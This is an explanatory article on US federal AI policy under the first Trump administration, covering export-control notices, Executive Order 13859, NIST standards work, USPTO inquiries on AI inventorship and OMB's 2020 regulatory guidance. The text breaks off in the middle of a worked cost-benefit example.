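# US federal AI actions in the Federal Register under the first Trump administration, 2017 to 2021

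## The Federal Register and the 2018 notice on exporting emerging technology

The Federal Register is the US government's official daily journal, which publishes executive orders, proposed and final regulations, and agency notices. During Donald Trump's first term, from January 2017 to January 2021, much of the executive branch's early policy on artificial intelligence (AI) appeared there. The rest appeared in related plans and memoranda.

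These documents differ in legal force. An executive order is a signed directive from the president to executive agencies. It must rest on existing law, it generally binds the agencies and not the public, and a later president can revoke it. A proposed rule is a draft regulation on which an agency invites comment, and it is not yet binding. A final rule binds the public, and most final rules go into the Code of Federal Regulations. An interim final rule is binding while the agency is still collecting comments. Agencies use requests for comments and advance notices of proposed rulemaking only to put questions to the public. An agency issues an advance notice before it has drafted any rule, although the Register files it under "Proposed Rules". The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews agency budgets and significant regulations, also issues memoranda that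 instruct agencies, not companies. OMB usually posts them on its own site.

Several of the later documents borrow a definition of AI that Congress wrote into section 238(g) of the defense authorization act for 2019, which became law on August 13, 2018. It has five parts:

1. a system that performs tasks in varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight, or that learns from experience and improves with data;
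2. a system, in software, hardware or another form, that handles tasks calling for abilities like a person's, such as perceiving, thinking, planning, learning, communicating or acting physically;
3. a system built to think or behave as people do, for example a neural network or a cognitive architecture (a computer model of how a mind is organised);
4. a group of methods for approximating a cognitive task, of which machine learning is one;
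5. a system meant to act rationally, such as a software agent or robot that perceives, plans, reasons, learns, communicates, decides and acts to reach its goals.

One part is enough, so almost any machine learning qualifies.

The Federal Register published little about AI itself in 2017 and early 2018, and no executive order on it. The closest notices dealt with single products. For example, the federal highway safety agency announced voluntary guidance for automated driving systems in September 2017, and in January 2018 it asked which of its rules impeded driverless cars. The Commerce Department's November 2018 notice was much broader because it raised the possibility of requiring export licences for the whole field of AI.

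### Section 1758

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, licenses exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Its Export Administration Regulations include the Commerce Control List, where each controlled item has a numbered entry with a technical description. An item that falls under the regulations but matches no entry is labelled EAR99, and exporters can send it to most places without a licence. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country, so laboratories with foreign staff follow these rules closely.

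The defense act that defined AI also contained the Export Control Reform Act. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* explains that this statute, unlike earlier export control statutes, has no expiry date. Section 1758 (50 U.S.C. 4817) requires the president to set up a standing process for identifying "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and that existing controls do not cover. The departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State take part, drawing on public and classified information, reviews of foreign investments and advisory committees. They must also give the public a chance to comment.

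The agencies must weigh three factors:

- how far the technology has developed in foreign countries;
- what effect export controls may have on its development in the United States;
- how well controls would limit its spread abroad.

All three criteria would weigh against export controls on a technology that foreign rivals already have, whose development American firms fund with foreign sales, and that anyone can copy.

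Once the process has identified a technology, Commerce "shall establish appropriate controls". It chooses the level of control but must at least require a licence for exports to any country under a US embargo, "including an arms embargo", a phrase that brings in China. Commerce can act by regulation or through interim controls, for example by informing a single company that it needs a licence. The State Department must also propose each control to the relevant international export control group. If the group has not adopted it after three years, the responsible US agency may decide whether national security justifies keeping the control unilaterally.

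Identifying a technology as "emerging" also makes it a "critical technology" for reviews of foreign investment, according to Debevoise & Plimpton's *What Is On The Horizon For Export Controls on "Emerging Technologies"?* (2019). The government could therefore scrutinize a start-up's fundraising as well as its sales. But Congress set no deadline for identifying the first technology and required only a report every 180 days.

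### The notice of November 19, 2018

The Bureau of Industry and Security published *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018) at page 58201 of volume 83 of the Federal Register. It was an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, so it imposed no licence requirement. The bureau named fourteen "representative" categories and asked whether they contained specific technologies worth controlling. The categories were AI; biotechnology; positioning, navigation and timing; microprocessors; advanced computing; data analytics; quantum information and sensing; logistics; additive manufacturing (3D printing); robotics; brain-computer interfaces; hypersonics; advanced materials; and surveillance technology such as faceprints and voiceprints.

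Under "artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning technology" the bureau put eleven entries.

| Entry | Examples in the notice | What the term means |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks and deep learning | Brain modelling, time series prediction, classification | Layers of simple computing units that learn patterns from data |
| Evolution and genetic computation | Genetic algorithms, genetic programming | Programs that vary candidate solutions and keep the best |
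| Reinforcement learning | None | Learning by trial and error from rewards |
| Computer vision | Object recognition, image understanding | Extracting information from images |
| Expert systems | Decision support, teaching systems | Programs that apply specialists' knowledge, often as explicit rules |
| Speech and audio processing | Speech recognition and production | Turning sound into text or data, and back |
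| Natural language processing | Machine translation | Handling ordinary written or spoken language |
| Planning | Scheduling, game playing | Choosing a sequence of actions to reach a goal |
| Audio and video manipulation | Voice cloning, deepfakes | Making or altering recordings of people |
| AI cloud technologies | None | AI tools and computing power for rent over a network |
| AI chipsets | None | Processors for AI work |

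This list covers roughly the topics of an AI textbook, plus deepfakes, cloud services and chips. It works as a prompt for comments, but none of its entries could go onto the control list as written. Computer vision, for example, is used in phones that unlock when they recognise their owner's face, cameras that reject cracked bottles on a filling line, and software that finds missile launchers in satellite photographs. If the control list read "computer vision", the bottling camera would need the same licence as the missile-launcher software. A workable entry has to name technical features that a product either has or lacks. Cremean (2026), in a law review article on export controls for AI software, likewise argues that such controls must be narrowly written.

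The bureau put seven questions to the public:

1. How should it define emerging technology?
2. What criteria would pick out the technologies within these categories that matter to national security?
3. What sources could help identify them?
4. Which other categories deserved review?
5. How far had these technologies developed in the United States and elsewhere?
6. What would controls do to American technological leadership?
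7. Were there other approaches, including a stage of maturity at which a technology should come up for control?

Congress had not defined "emerging," so the bureau was in effect asking exporters to help define the category it might use to restrict them.

Commerce also said in the notice that it did not seek to expand its jurisdiction to technologies outside the existing regulations, such as "fundamental research," meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. This eased much of the universities' worry but helped companies less, because their unpublished work on AI does not count as fundamental research.

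### Objections and support

Commenters at first had thirty days to respond. The Association of American Universities and three other associations asked for more time in a December 4 letter, *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies ANPRM* (2018), and the Bureau of Industry and Security moved the deadline from December 19 to January 10, 2019. The notice drew more than 200 responses, according to Schwarber's *Research Stakeholders Urge Caution in Creating Export Controls for 'Emerging Technologies'* (2019).

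The universities welcomed the exemption for fundamental research but warned that broad or vague controls would "stifle scientific progress and impede research". They wanted the controls to apply to particular countries of concern rather than worldwide, and they asked for academics to be included on the advisory committee. The National Venture Capital Association worried that a start-up that hires abroad would need licences before its foreign engineers could see its technology. The Optical Society, a scientific society for optics and photonics, thought the comment period was so short that the bureau should suspend the rulemaking and talk to industry first.

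Many companies objected less to controls than to the list of technologies. Schwarber reports that IBM had called for new controls on a "narrow list" of emerging technologies, but found that many of the categories included "longstanding and widely used technologies with global availability". Castro and New (2018), writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy institute, recommended no controls on AI and pointed out that researchers had publicly demonstrated machine translation in 1954. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2019), a digital rights group, repeated their observation that expert systems had been in use for almost forty years. According to the US-China Business Council's *Defining "Emerging Technologies"*, Boeing wanted the definition to exclude anything "ubiquitous in the US or globally". United Technologies and the carmakers' association proposed a stricter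 test that would let Commerce control only technology "required" for specific and identifiable weapons, intelligence tools or the like.

Neural networks were decades old in 2018, but the versions that mattered for security were more recent, so the field's age was not a strong argument against calling the technology emerging. However, the commenters did show that the bureau had listed fields when it needed to list products.

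The R Street Institute (2019), a free-market think tank, warned that the United States could lose its existing lead if it put up barriers to American tools such as Google's TensorFlow, which developers around the world used to build their AI.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, supported stronger controls. Its *Comments to the Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* called the existing system "too close to its Cold War roots". The old method measured how close a Soviet competitor was to the state of the art and set a technical threshold accordingly. CSIS wanted officials to ask instead whether the United States wanted to transfer a technology to China, and whether blocking the transfer would do more harm than good at home. This is an argument for controlling exports by destination, which avoids some of the problems of defining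 controls by field name.

The most detailed advice on AI came from Matheny (2019), in *ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies*, on behalf of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Matheny assessed each layer of the industry and argued that software was a poor target for controls because it is easy to steal and hard to define in law. Careful researchers would share too little for fear of breaking the rule, while "the brazen will exploit the ambiguity". Matheny made an exception for narrow controls on tools for censorship and mass surveillance. Matheny argued that chips were also a poor target, because buyers would learn to make their own. After export controls stopped Intel from supplying processors for a Chinese supercomputer, China used domestic ones, and the machine became the fastest in the world.

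Matheny recommended controlling the equipment that makes chips. American firms sold 47% of it, Japanese firms 30% and Dutch firms over 17%, and a set of the latest lithography machines cost $120 million. Few countries could replace such equipment, and unlike software, it could not be smuggled out on a memory stick.

### From one narrow rule to the models themselves

Executive Order 13859, issued in February 2019, listed protecting American AI technology from rivals among its aims but imposed no export controls. Debevoise & Plimpton noted that Commerce was still reviewing the comments on its 2018 notice that September.

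The first control on AI software took effect on January 6, 2020, without a prior round of comment on the rule itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) required a licence for every destination except Canada. It was an interim final rule, and it covered only software "specially designed" for training a deep convolutional neural network, a type of network suited to images, to analyse geospatial imagery and point clouds (sets of data points in a coordinate system). The software also had to do all of the following:

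- give the user a graphical interface for marking objects, such as vehicles or houses, as positive and negative samples;
- even out differences of scale, colour and rotation in the positive samples;
- train the network on those samples to detect the object;
- find the object in new imagery by matching its rotational pattern.

The entry did not cover a program with only three of these features, or one without a graphical interface. It reduced computer vision to criteria an exporter could check against a product, and it shows how little of a field this kind of entry covers.

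White & Case (2020), a law firm, described the rule as the first emerging-technology control. However, in 2020 the bureau cited the Export Control Reform Act as a whole, without mentioning section 1758 or its own 2018 notice. It used the "0Y521 series", a temporary holding class dating from 2012. The bureau described the rule and its first extension as "consistent with Section 1758" only later, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022). That document extended the control for a third year because the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group of states that coordinates such controls, had not met formally in 2020 and had too little time for the American proposal in 2021. The bureau's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* gives January 6, 2023 as the date on which the software would revert to EAR99 unless the bureau acted. As of June 2026,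 the table in that supplement showed no further extension.

The Bureau of Industry and Security made more use of Section 1758 for other technologies. In *Identification and Review of Controls for Certain Foundational Technologies*, an advance notice of August 27, 2020, it relied expressly on the section to ask about established technologies on which foreign militaries might depend. Its examples included lasers, sensors, underwater systems and the chipmaking equipment that Matheny had recommended controlling. That October, the bureau applied the section to six technologies that the Wassenaar members had already agreed to control, among them software for chip lithography. For facial recognition, it instead asked for comments in July 2020 under its crime-control powers, which serve human rights aims.

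Progress on the rest of the 2018 list was slow. In October 2021 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) again asked for public comments on brain-computer interfaces, a category that had drawn about 13 comments the first time. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies Still Not in Place* reports that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, complained that Commerce had still not carried out the 2018 law. This criticism was fair for AI but too harsh for the six technologies of October 2020.

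The large controls on AI came later, mostly under other legal powers. In October 2022 Commerce restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. In January 2025 it extended controls to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, in a rule that the second Trump administration chose not to enforce. Both measures rested on the general authority of the 2018 Act, not section 1758. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the AI company Anthropic requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own employees, could use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The letter cited the interim-control power in section 1758 and a separate regulation on military-intelligence users, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). An expert cited by the Miami Herald called it the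 first use of that interim power. Anthropic could not screen out foreigners at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone. The legal ground was uncertain. Mayer Brown notes that the bureau had held in three advisory opinions that remote access to cloud software is not an export. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that no interagency review had preceded the letter and that none was required, S&P Global (2026) reported. Yet the interim power in the U.S. Code applies to technology "identified pursuant to" the interagency process, so a challenger could readily argue that it did not cover these models. One of Anthropic's customers sued. Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, after the company had added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

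## 2019: the American AI Initiative, the standards plan and the patent office's questions

On February 11, three months after the export notice, Trump signed the first executive order on AI, *Executive Order 13859* (2019), titled "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence." It appeared in the Federal Register three days later (84 FR 3967). The order launched the American AI Initiative, a federal strategy for keeping the United States ahead in AI research and use, and directed agencies on what to fund, which data to open up and whom to train.

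### Executive Order 13859

Trump set out five principles for the Initiative:

1. drive breakthroughs in AI across government, industry and universities;
2. drive the development of technical standards and reduce barriers to safe testing and deployment;
3. train workers to develop and apply AI;
4. foster public trust in AI and protect civil liberties, privacy and American values;
5. open markets to American AI companies while keeping critical technology away from rivals.

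The fifth principle joined two aims that many commenters on the 2018 export notice had found hard to reconcile.

Agencies had six objectives. They were to sustain investment in research, widen access to federal data, models and computers, and reduce barriers to the use of AI. They were also to seek standards that made systems harder to attack, train researchers and users, and carry out a plan to protect the American lead. The objectives applied to "implementing agencies", those that research or use AI, give educational grants or regulate AI's applications. The co-chairs of the Select Committee on AI, an interagency body under the White House's National Science and Technology Council, decided which agencies qualified.

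The main tasks had deadlines:

| Deadline | Who | Task |
|---|---|---|
| May 12, 2019 (90 days) | OMB | Ask the public which federal data and models to open or improve |
| May 12, 2019 | Select Committee | Recommend education and workforce measures focused on American citizens |
| June 11, 2019 (120 days) | OMB | Update guidance on agencies' inventories of data and source code |
| June 11, 2019 | National security adviser | Give the president a plan to protect the American lead |
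| August 10, 2019 (180 days) | OMB | Issue guidance to agencies on regulating AI, after publishing a draft |
| August 10, 2019 | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Issue a plan for federal work on technical standards |
| August 10, 2019 | Select Committee | Recommend ways to give federally funded researchers better use of cloud computing |
| 180 days after OMB's guidance | Implementing agencies with regulatory powers | Submit plans for following the guidance |
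| Every year | Agencies that fund or do research | Name the programs that give AI priority and estimate their spending |

OMB did not finish the regulatory guidance until November 2020. The protection plan came from a separate national security memorandum issued the same day as the executive order. Officials could classify the whole plan, so outsiders had little way to check what it required.

Other tasks had no deadline and softer wording. Six agencies with large computers, including NASA and the Departments of Defense and Energy, were to give AI work priority on those machines "to the extent appropriate". Agencies that gave educational grants were to "consider" AI a priority in existing fellowships, with preference for American citizens where the law allowed.

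The order provided no money, because only Congress can appropriate funds. It directed research agencies to "budget an amount for AI R&D that is appropriate for this prioritization", but gave no figure, and it made all the work "subject to the availability of appropriations". An agency could therefore comply by moving funds from other research. Nobody outside the government could sue if an agency missed a task, because the order created no enforceable rights.

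Section 9 defines "artificial intelligence" as "the full extent of Federal investments in AI", including research, prototypes, data sets and standards. This definition is circular, and it describes a budget category instead of a technology. It makes sense in the passages on research spending but not in the passage on regulation, because a privately built medical program is not a federal investment. Agencies had to find a working definition elsewhere. NIST, for example, wrote its own and pointed readers to the five-part definition in section 238(g).

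### Data, spending figures and the 2020 Act

OMB published its request for comment on data, *Identifying Priority Access or Quality Improvements for Federal Data and Models* (2019), on July 10, 2019, about two months late. Acting director Russell Vought gave the public 30 days to respond. OMB grouped the obstacles by whether the data were public but hard to use (for instance, too big to download), restricted in use, or closed altogether. For each group, it asked what research would speed up if access improved. It also asked where pre-trained models would help most. These models have already been trained on a large data set, so researchers can adapt them to a new task with much less data.

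Michael Kratsios, then the president's deputy assistant for technology policy, said in a statement quoted in Nextgov's *OMB* (2019) that releasing data was "critical to drive top-notch AI research", but that the administration also had to protect privacy and civil liberties. The Center for Data Innovation, which had opposed export controls on AI, was among those who commented on the notice. In *Comments to OMB on Federal Data and Models for AI R&D*, Castro urged OMB to make the exercise permanent, with demand from users guiding what agencies released. A single 30-day notice was a weak substitute, because researchers often do not know that an agency holds the data they need, and few of them read the Federal Register.

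The yearly spending estimates lasted longer. Agencies reported them through the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Program, which coordinates federal computing research. The first figures, which covered only civilian research, were published in September 2019. Until then the government had no regular public count of what it spent on AI research, so nobody could tell whether Trump's order to prioritize it was changing budgets.

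Congress then gave the Initiative a basis in statute through the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The Act was part of the defense authorization act for 2021, which became law on January 1, 2021, after Congress overrode Trump's veto of the whole bill. A later president could revoke the order but not the Act. The Act also improved the definition of AI, describing it as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set.

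NIST's *A Report to Congress*, dated March 2022, describes several of the new law's provisions. The law created an advisory committee for the president and the National AI Initiative Office, and put into statute the AI research institutes that the National Science Foundation had launched in October 2019. It let agencies fund curated data sets and testbeds where users could evaluate a system before deploying it. It also required NIST to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which was not in Trump's order.

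### The standards plan

NIST, the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory, finished its AI standards plan one day before the deadline. The order required the plan to cover the government's priority needs for AI standards, the standards bodies that federal agencies should join to take leading roles, and the opportunities and challenges for American leadership. NIST published a request for information on May 1, 2019, which drew 97 comments, and held a workshop for more than 400 people. It then circulated a draft in July, and over 40 organisations commented on it, according to Inside Privacy (2019).

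The result, NIST's *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019), deals with standards in the sense of documents that a recognised body approves by consensus and that people can use again and again. NIST named nine areas:

- a shared vocabulary for the field;
- data, and ways of representing knowledge;
- how people interact with AI systems, including usability and accessibility;
- metrics for measuring AI systems;
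- networking;
- methods of testing performance and reporting the results;
- safety;
- the management of risk;
- trustworthiness.

Trustworthiness was the only one of the nine areas for which NIST found no finished standard. NIST used the word to cover accuracy, explainability, resiliency, safety, reliability, objectivity and security, and acknowledged that people had limited ability to measure these qualities in AI systems. Commenters broadly agreed that ethical considerations belonged in standards, but NIST thought it was unclear how to include them and whether the science was ready.

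These gaps matter because, according to NIST, a standard that comes too early can hold back better versions of a technology nobody yet understands well. If it comes too late, companies that have already built their products another way can use their market power to ignore it. By NIST's reasoning, terminology and testing methods were ready for standards in 2019, while safety, risk management and parts of trustworthiness needed research first.

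NIST preferred voluntary consensus standards. Open bodies agree on these standards, largely with industry's expertise, and they bind no one unless a law or contract adopts them. Federal policy already favoured them, on the grounds that they spare the government the cost of writing its own, encourage trade and draw on private knowledge. NIST contrasted its approach with that of unnamed governments that manage standards centrally to help domestic industry, "sometimes at the expense of a competitive, open marketplace". The American approach also has a drawback, since the firms that can afford to send engineers to years of committee meetings have the most influence over the text.

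The plan made four recommendations:

1. improve knowledge and coordination among agencies, with a single federal standards coordinator;
2. fund research on how to put trustworthiness into standards and tests;
3. expand partnerships with industry and universities, including on benchmarks;
4. promote American priorities abroad and track other governments' strategies.

NIST did less than Trump had asked for on the order's second requirement. It listed the bodies working on AI, such as the joint international committee SC 42, founded in October 2017, but "intentionally" gave none of them priority. It let each agency choose which ones to take part in and whether to monitor, participate, influence or lead. This was sensible in a field where new groups kept forming.

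Elham Tabassi of NIST became the coordinator, and a working group of agencies followed in April 2021. The government had adopted a plan for deeper engagement but had not funded the staff to carry it out. Tabassi's office surveyed the agencies and found that their direct participation in AI standards work was "minimal", in some cases for lack of resources.

The risk framework has had more influence. NIST published its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* on January 26, 2023, and added a supplement on generative AI in July 2024. Companies and agencies can use the framework voluntarily to find and manage risks, and it addresses trustworthiness, which NIST had found hard to measure in its 2019 plan. In July 2025 the second Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the framework. NIST later added a notice to the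 framework saying that a revision was in progress, but the revised version had not appeared as of August 2026.

Work on standards has continued. In March, NIST (2026) described a pilot project for "zero drafts", in which NIST prepares a first text with public comment and works with others to submit it to a standards body. It had already published two outlines, one on testing and one on documenting data sets and models. This fits the 2019 advice to get involved early, when a committee is still settling the scope of a standard. In July, NIST launched a platform for grading AI models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

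By November the agency was using "Super Intelligence (SI)" in the titles of new documents. On November 9, NIST (2026) published a draft vocabulary of attacks on such systems, intended to inform other standards. On November 24, NIST requested comments on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which covers how to measure uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using a model.

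### The patent office's two requests

The order did not assign any task by name to the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), another part of the Commerce Department. The USPTO asked its questions after holding a conference on AI in January 2019 and, according to White & Case, after Stephen Thaler filed patent applications naming an AI system called DABUS as the inventor.

The USPTO's *Request for Comments on Patenting Artificial Intelligence Inventions*, published on August 27, 2019 (84 Fed. Reg. 44889), contained twelve questions. Director Andrei Iancu stressed that the office had taken no position.

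Three of the questions dealt with inventors and owners. In American law the inventor is the person who conceives the invention, which means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working thing. Suppose a chemist gives a trained model a target protein, and the model returns a useful molecule that nobody had thought of. If only humans can be inventors and no human conceived the molecule, no one can patent it. The USPTO asked which human contributions could count as conception, and gave as examples designing the algorithm, structuring the data, and running the algorithm and obtaining the results. It also asked whether the law needed revising to cover inventions that something other than a person had helped conceive, and whether anyone new should be able to own the patent, such as the company that trained the AI.

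Two more questions concerned disclosure. An applicant must describe an invention fully enough to show possession of it, and must enable a skilled person to make and use it. For software, this usually means setting out an algorithm. In a deep-learning system, the weights change during training, in the notice's words, "without human intervention or knowledge". The maker can describe the design, the data and the training method without being able to explain why the system gives a particular answer. The USPTO asked whether it should require more detail about such systems, and how an applicant could enable others to reproduce an unpredictable system.

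Another question, whether AI changes the level of ordinary skill, could affect every field. An invention cannot be patented if it would be obvious to a person of ordinary skill in its field. If ordinary skill comes to include the use of AI, more inventions will be obvious and fewer will qualify for patents.

USPTO's *Request for Comments on Intellectual Property Protection for Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2019) followed on October 30, at page 58141, with thirteen questions on copyright, trademarks, databases and trade secrets. The first was whether copyright should protect a work that an AI produced without a person contributing expression to it. The second was how much human involvement would be enough, and whether designing the algorithm, choosing the training data or merely causing the AI to produce the work would qualify.

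Many AI systems learn from large volumes of copyrighted material. The USPTO's third question was whether existing law, including the fair use doctrine, which permits some copying without permission, dealt adequately with this. The office also asked whether authors should receive recognition for such use. It could not have acted on the answers by itself, because the Copyright Office registers copyrights and the courts decide what is fair use.

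The USPTO lists about a hundred responses to this second notice. OpenAI, Getty Images, the Authors Guild, the Motion Picture Association and the Electronic Frontier Foundation sent comments, almost three years before ChatGPT's release. In 2023, the Authors Guild sued OpenAI over the training of its models. According to the Copyright Alliance, both comment periods closed about four weeks later than originally planned, on November 8, 2019, and January 10, 2020.

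### The 2020 report and the current rule on inventors

On October 6, 2020, the USPTO published *Public Views on Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property Policy*, which summarised about 200 comments and changed no rules. Most commenters thought existing law was adequate for AI. JD Supra, a legal news site, quotes the report's finding of "a general sense" that intellectual property laws "are calibrated correctly". Most also said that current AI could not invent or author anything without human intervention, according to Marshall Gerstein's *USPTO Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property Policy October 2020 Report* (2020).

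The legal blog Inside Global Tech sets out the patent answers in more detail:

| Issue | Most or many commenters | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Inventors | Current law works, and a person who uses AI as a tool can still be the inventor | Revisit the question when AI reaches human-level general intelligence; a few thought it already had |
| Owners | Keep ownership with people and companies | Consider giving rights to those who train, own or control the AI |
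| Disclosure | AI needs no special rules | Applicants may struggle to describe a system whose logic is partly unknown |
| Earlier publications that can block a patent | AI raises no special issue | AI could produce huge numbers of them, perhaps on purpose |

On new rights in data the commenters were split. Supporters wanted to protect companies' data while still letting newcomers train on them.

The majority view on inventors rested partly on a judgment about the technology of 2019, and that judgment could become outdated without any change in the law. Some commenters already rejected it. USPTO's *Request for Comments Regarding Artificial Intelligence and Inventorship* (2023) cites Ryan Abbott, a law professor who represented Thaler, for the view that AI can generate patentable inventions without an inventive contribution from a human.

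Thaler's case settled that an AI cannot be named as the inventor on a US patent. The USPTO refused the DABUS applications in April 2020, a district court upheld the refusal in 2021, and the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit agreed in *Thaler v. Vidal* in 2022. The Patent Act calls an inventor an "individual", and the court found nothing in the Act to suggest that Congress meant anything but a human being. The court did not decide whether people could patent inventions made with AI's help. In March 2025, another appeals court ruled against Thaler on copyright, holding that a work must have a human author.

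The USPTO issued guidance on the open question in February 2024. It used the *Pannu* factors, a court test for joint inventorship, to judge whether a person had contributed enough to an invention made with AI. The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) withdrew that approach on November 28, 2025. The office reasoned that AI is not a person and so cannot be a joint inventor, which means the test does not apply when one person works with AI. It now treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and asks only whether the human conceived the invention. The *Pannu* factors still apply when several people work on an invention together. Examiners must reject any application that names an AI as inventor, and the office will not accept a priority claim based on a foreign application whose only named inventor is an AI.

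Garg and Chagoya Cortés (2026), in *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (November 2025)*, call this a significant policy shift. Rich and Borella (2025) argue that the case law hasn't changed, and that a new administration has merely told examiners to read it more generously. They are right about the case law, but the shift could still matter to the chemist. Under the 2024 approach, an examiner would have asked how much the chemist contributed. Now the question is whether the chemist had a definite idea of the complete molecule. The guidance gives no worked example of someone who first saw the idea in an AI system's output. Examiners will rarely have to decide this, because the USPTO presumes that the inventors named on an application are the true ones. The issue is more likely to come up in court, when a competitor accused of infringement tries to have the patent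 invalidated.

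## November 2020: guidance to agencies on regulating AI

On November 17, 2020, OMB issued memorandum M-21-06, the guidance on regulating AI that Executive Order 13859 required. The memorandum was about 15 months late and came two weeks after Trump lost the election. Agencies' plans for following it were due in May 2021, after Joe Biden took office.

The memorandum told regulators how to decide whether to regulate AI, and most of its instructions say "should" instead of "must".

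### From the draft to the final text

The administration presented a draft at CES, the consumer electronics show in Las Vegas, in January 2020. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2020) called this a "highly orchestrated policy announcement". OMB's *Request for Comments on a Draft Memorandum* (2020) appeared in the Federal Register on January 13 (85 FR 1825). It linked to the draft on the White House website and gave the public until March 13 to respond. On the last day, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce praised the administration's leadership on AI in *200313 Comments AI Regulatory Guidance OMB* (2020).

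The draft and final versions both cover AI developed and used outside the federal government. Both borrow the five-part definition of AI from the 2019 defense act but focus on narrow AI, which learns to perform specialized tasks by extracting information from data. Vought's draft *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2020) explicitly excludes "strong" or "general" AI, by which OMB meant systems that might be conscious, that could match or outdo people across many fields, or that could improve their own general abilities. Vought's final *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2020) omits this exclusion.

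The omission of the draft's exclusion from the final text matters more now than in 2020, because a single model can now draft contracts, write software and tutor children. The exclusion might have covered such a model, since it does more than one specialized task. The final text does not exclude it, and it meets the statutory definition, but OMB wrote its advice with narrower systems in mind.

OMB made several other changes:

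| Subject | Draft, January 2020 | Final text, November 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Addressees | Heads of executive departments and agencies | The same, expressly including independent regulatory agencies |
| AI that lowers an existing risk | Compare it with the system it replaces | The same, and rules "presumably should permit" it |
| Risks named under "public trust" | Privacy, individual rights, autonomy, civil liberties | Personal choice replaces autonomy; public health, safety and security join the list |
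| Public participation in rulemaking | Agencies "should" provide ample opportunity | Agencies "must" |
| Reliance on private standards | Prefer voluntary consensus standards | The same, but agencies must not help established firms keep out competitors |
| Training data | Must be good enough for the intended use | No such sentence |
| Agency AI plans | Send to OMB | Send to OMB and post online |

The White House had less control over independent regulators, such as the Federal Trade Commission and the Consumer Product Safety Commission, and OMB did not then review their draft rules. By naming them, OMB made clear that it wanted them to follow the guidance, but it had little power to make them do so.

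It is hard to explain why OMB cut the sentence on training data. OMB also cut an instruction for agencies to consider how data quality might alter an AI system's risks and benefits. Poor data is one of the most common reasons a system that did well in testing does badly in use.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Finalizes AI Regulatory Framework and Directs Agencies to Develop Plans* found "a slight shift towards possible regulations" in the final text. The final text lists more risks than the draft and adds that narrow, evidence-based rules could help American companies compete, which supports that reading. But OMB also added the presumption in favor of AI that lowers risk and an instruction to agencies to avoid mandates on companies "that would harm innovation". On balance, the final text is more specific than the draft and about as reluctant to regulate.

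### How an agency was to decide

OMB spread its reasoning over the main text and a technical appendix, Appendix A. Put in order, it has four steps.

1. **Show a need for federal regulation.** The agency identifies the problem. It might be a market failure, such as buyers who cannot judge what they are buying, or a threat to privacy, civil liberties or security. The agency then checks whether existing federal, state or local rules, or private action, already deal with it.
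2. **Compare the AI with what it replaces.** The agency measures the system's risk against the risk people would face without it. Where there is no current system to compare, it considers the costs of going without the AI.
3. **Weigh costs and benefits.** The agency estimates both for each option, in physical units (such as accidents avoided) and in money. It describes in words whatever it cannot count, and considers who gains and who loses.
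4. **Choose a response in proportion to the risk.** The agency can write a rule, take a non-regulatory approach or do nothing.

OMB described four non-regulatory approaches. An agency could publish guidance for its sector, run pilot programs in which it waives some rules and collects data, rely on voluntary consensus standards, or rely on voluntary frameworks such as those for managing risk. In Appendix A, OMB suggested light measures for lower-risk AI, such as disclosure or consumer education.

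The ten principles in the main text say what an agency should keep in mind along the way. They fall into four groups:

| What OMB asked of a regulator | Principles | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Decide openly and on good evidence | Public participation; scientific integrity and information quality; interagency coordination | Consult the public, state the policy need, disclose the AI's strengths and weaknesses, and let other affected agencies comment |
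| Weigh the effects | Risk assessment and management; benefits and costs | Accept some risks, and compare the AI with existing systems |
| Write adaptable rules | Flexibility | Set the performance a product must reach and leave its design to the maker |
| Look for certain qualities in the AI | Public trust; fairness and non-discrimination; disclosure and transparency; safety and security | Consider privacy, discriminatory outcomes, whether people know they are dealing with AI, and attacks on the system |

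An invented example shows how the steps work and where they leave a gap. Suppose a company wants to sell a tool that checks scans for a type of cancer. Of 10,000 people screened, 200 have the disease. The regulator puts the harm from each false alarm at $1,000, for the extra tests and worry, and the harm from each missed cancer at $200,000.

| | Doctors alone | AI tool | AI tool on a more sensitive setting |
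|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| False alarms | 980 | 490 | 700 |
| Total errors | 1,010 | 530 | 730 |
| Cost of errors | $6.98 million | $8.49 million | $6.70 million |

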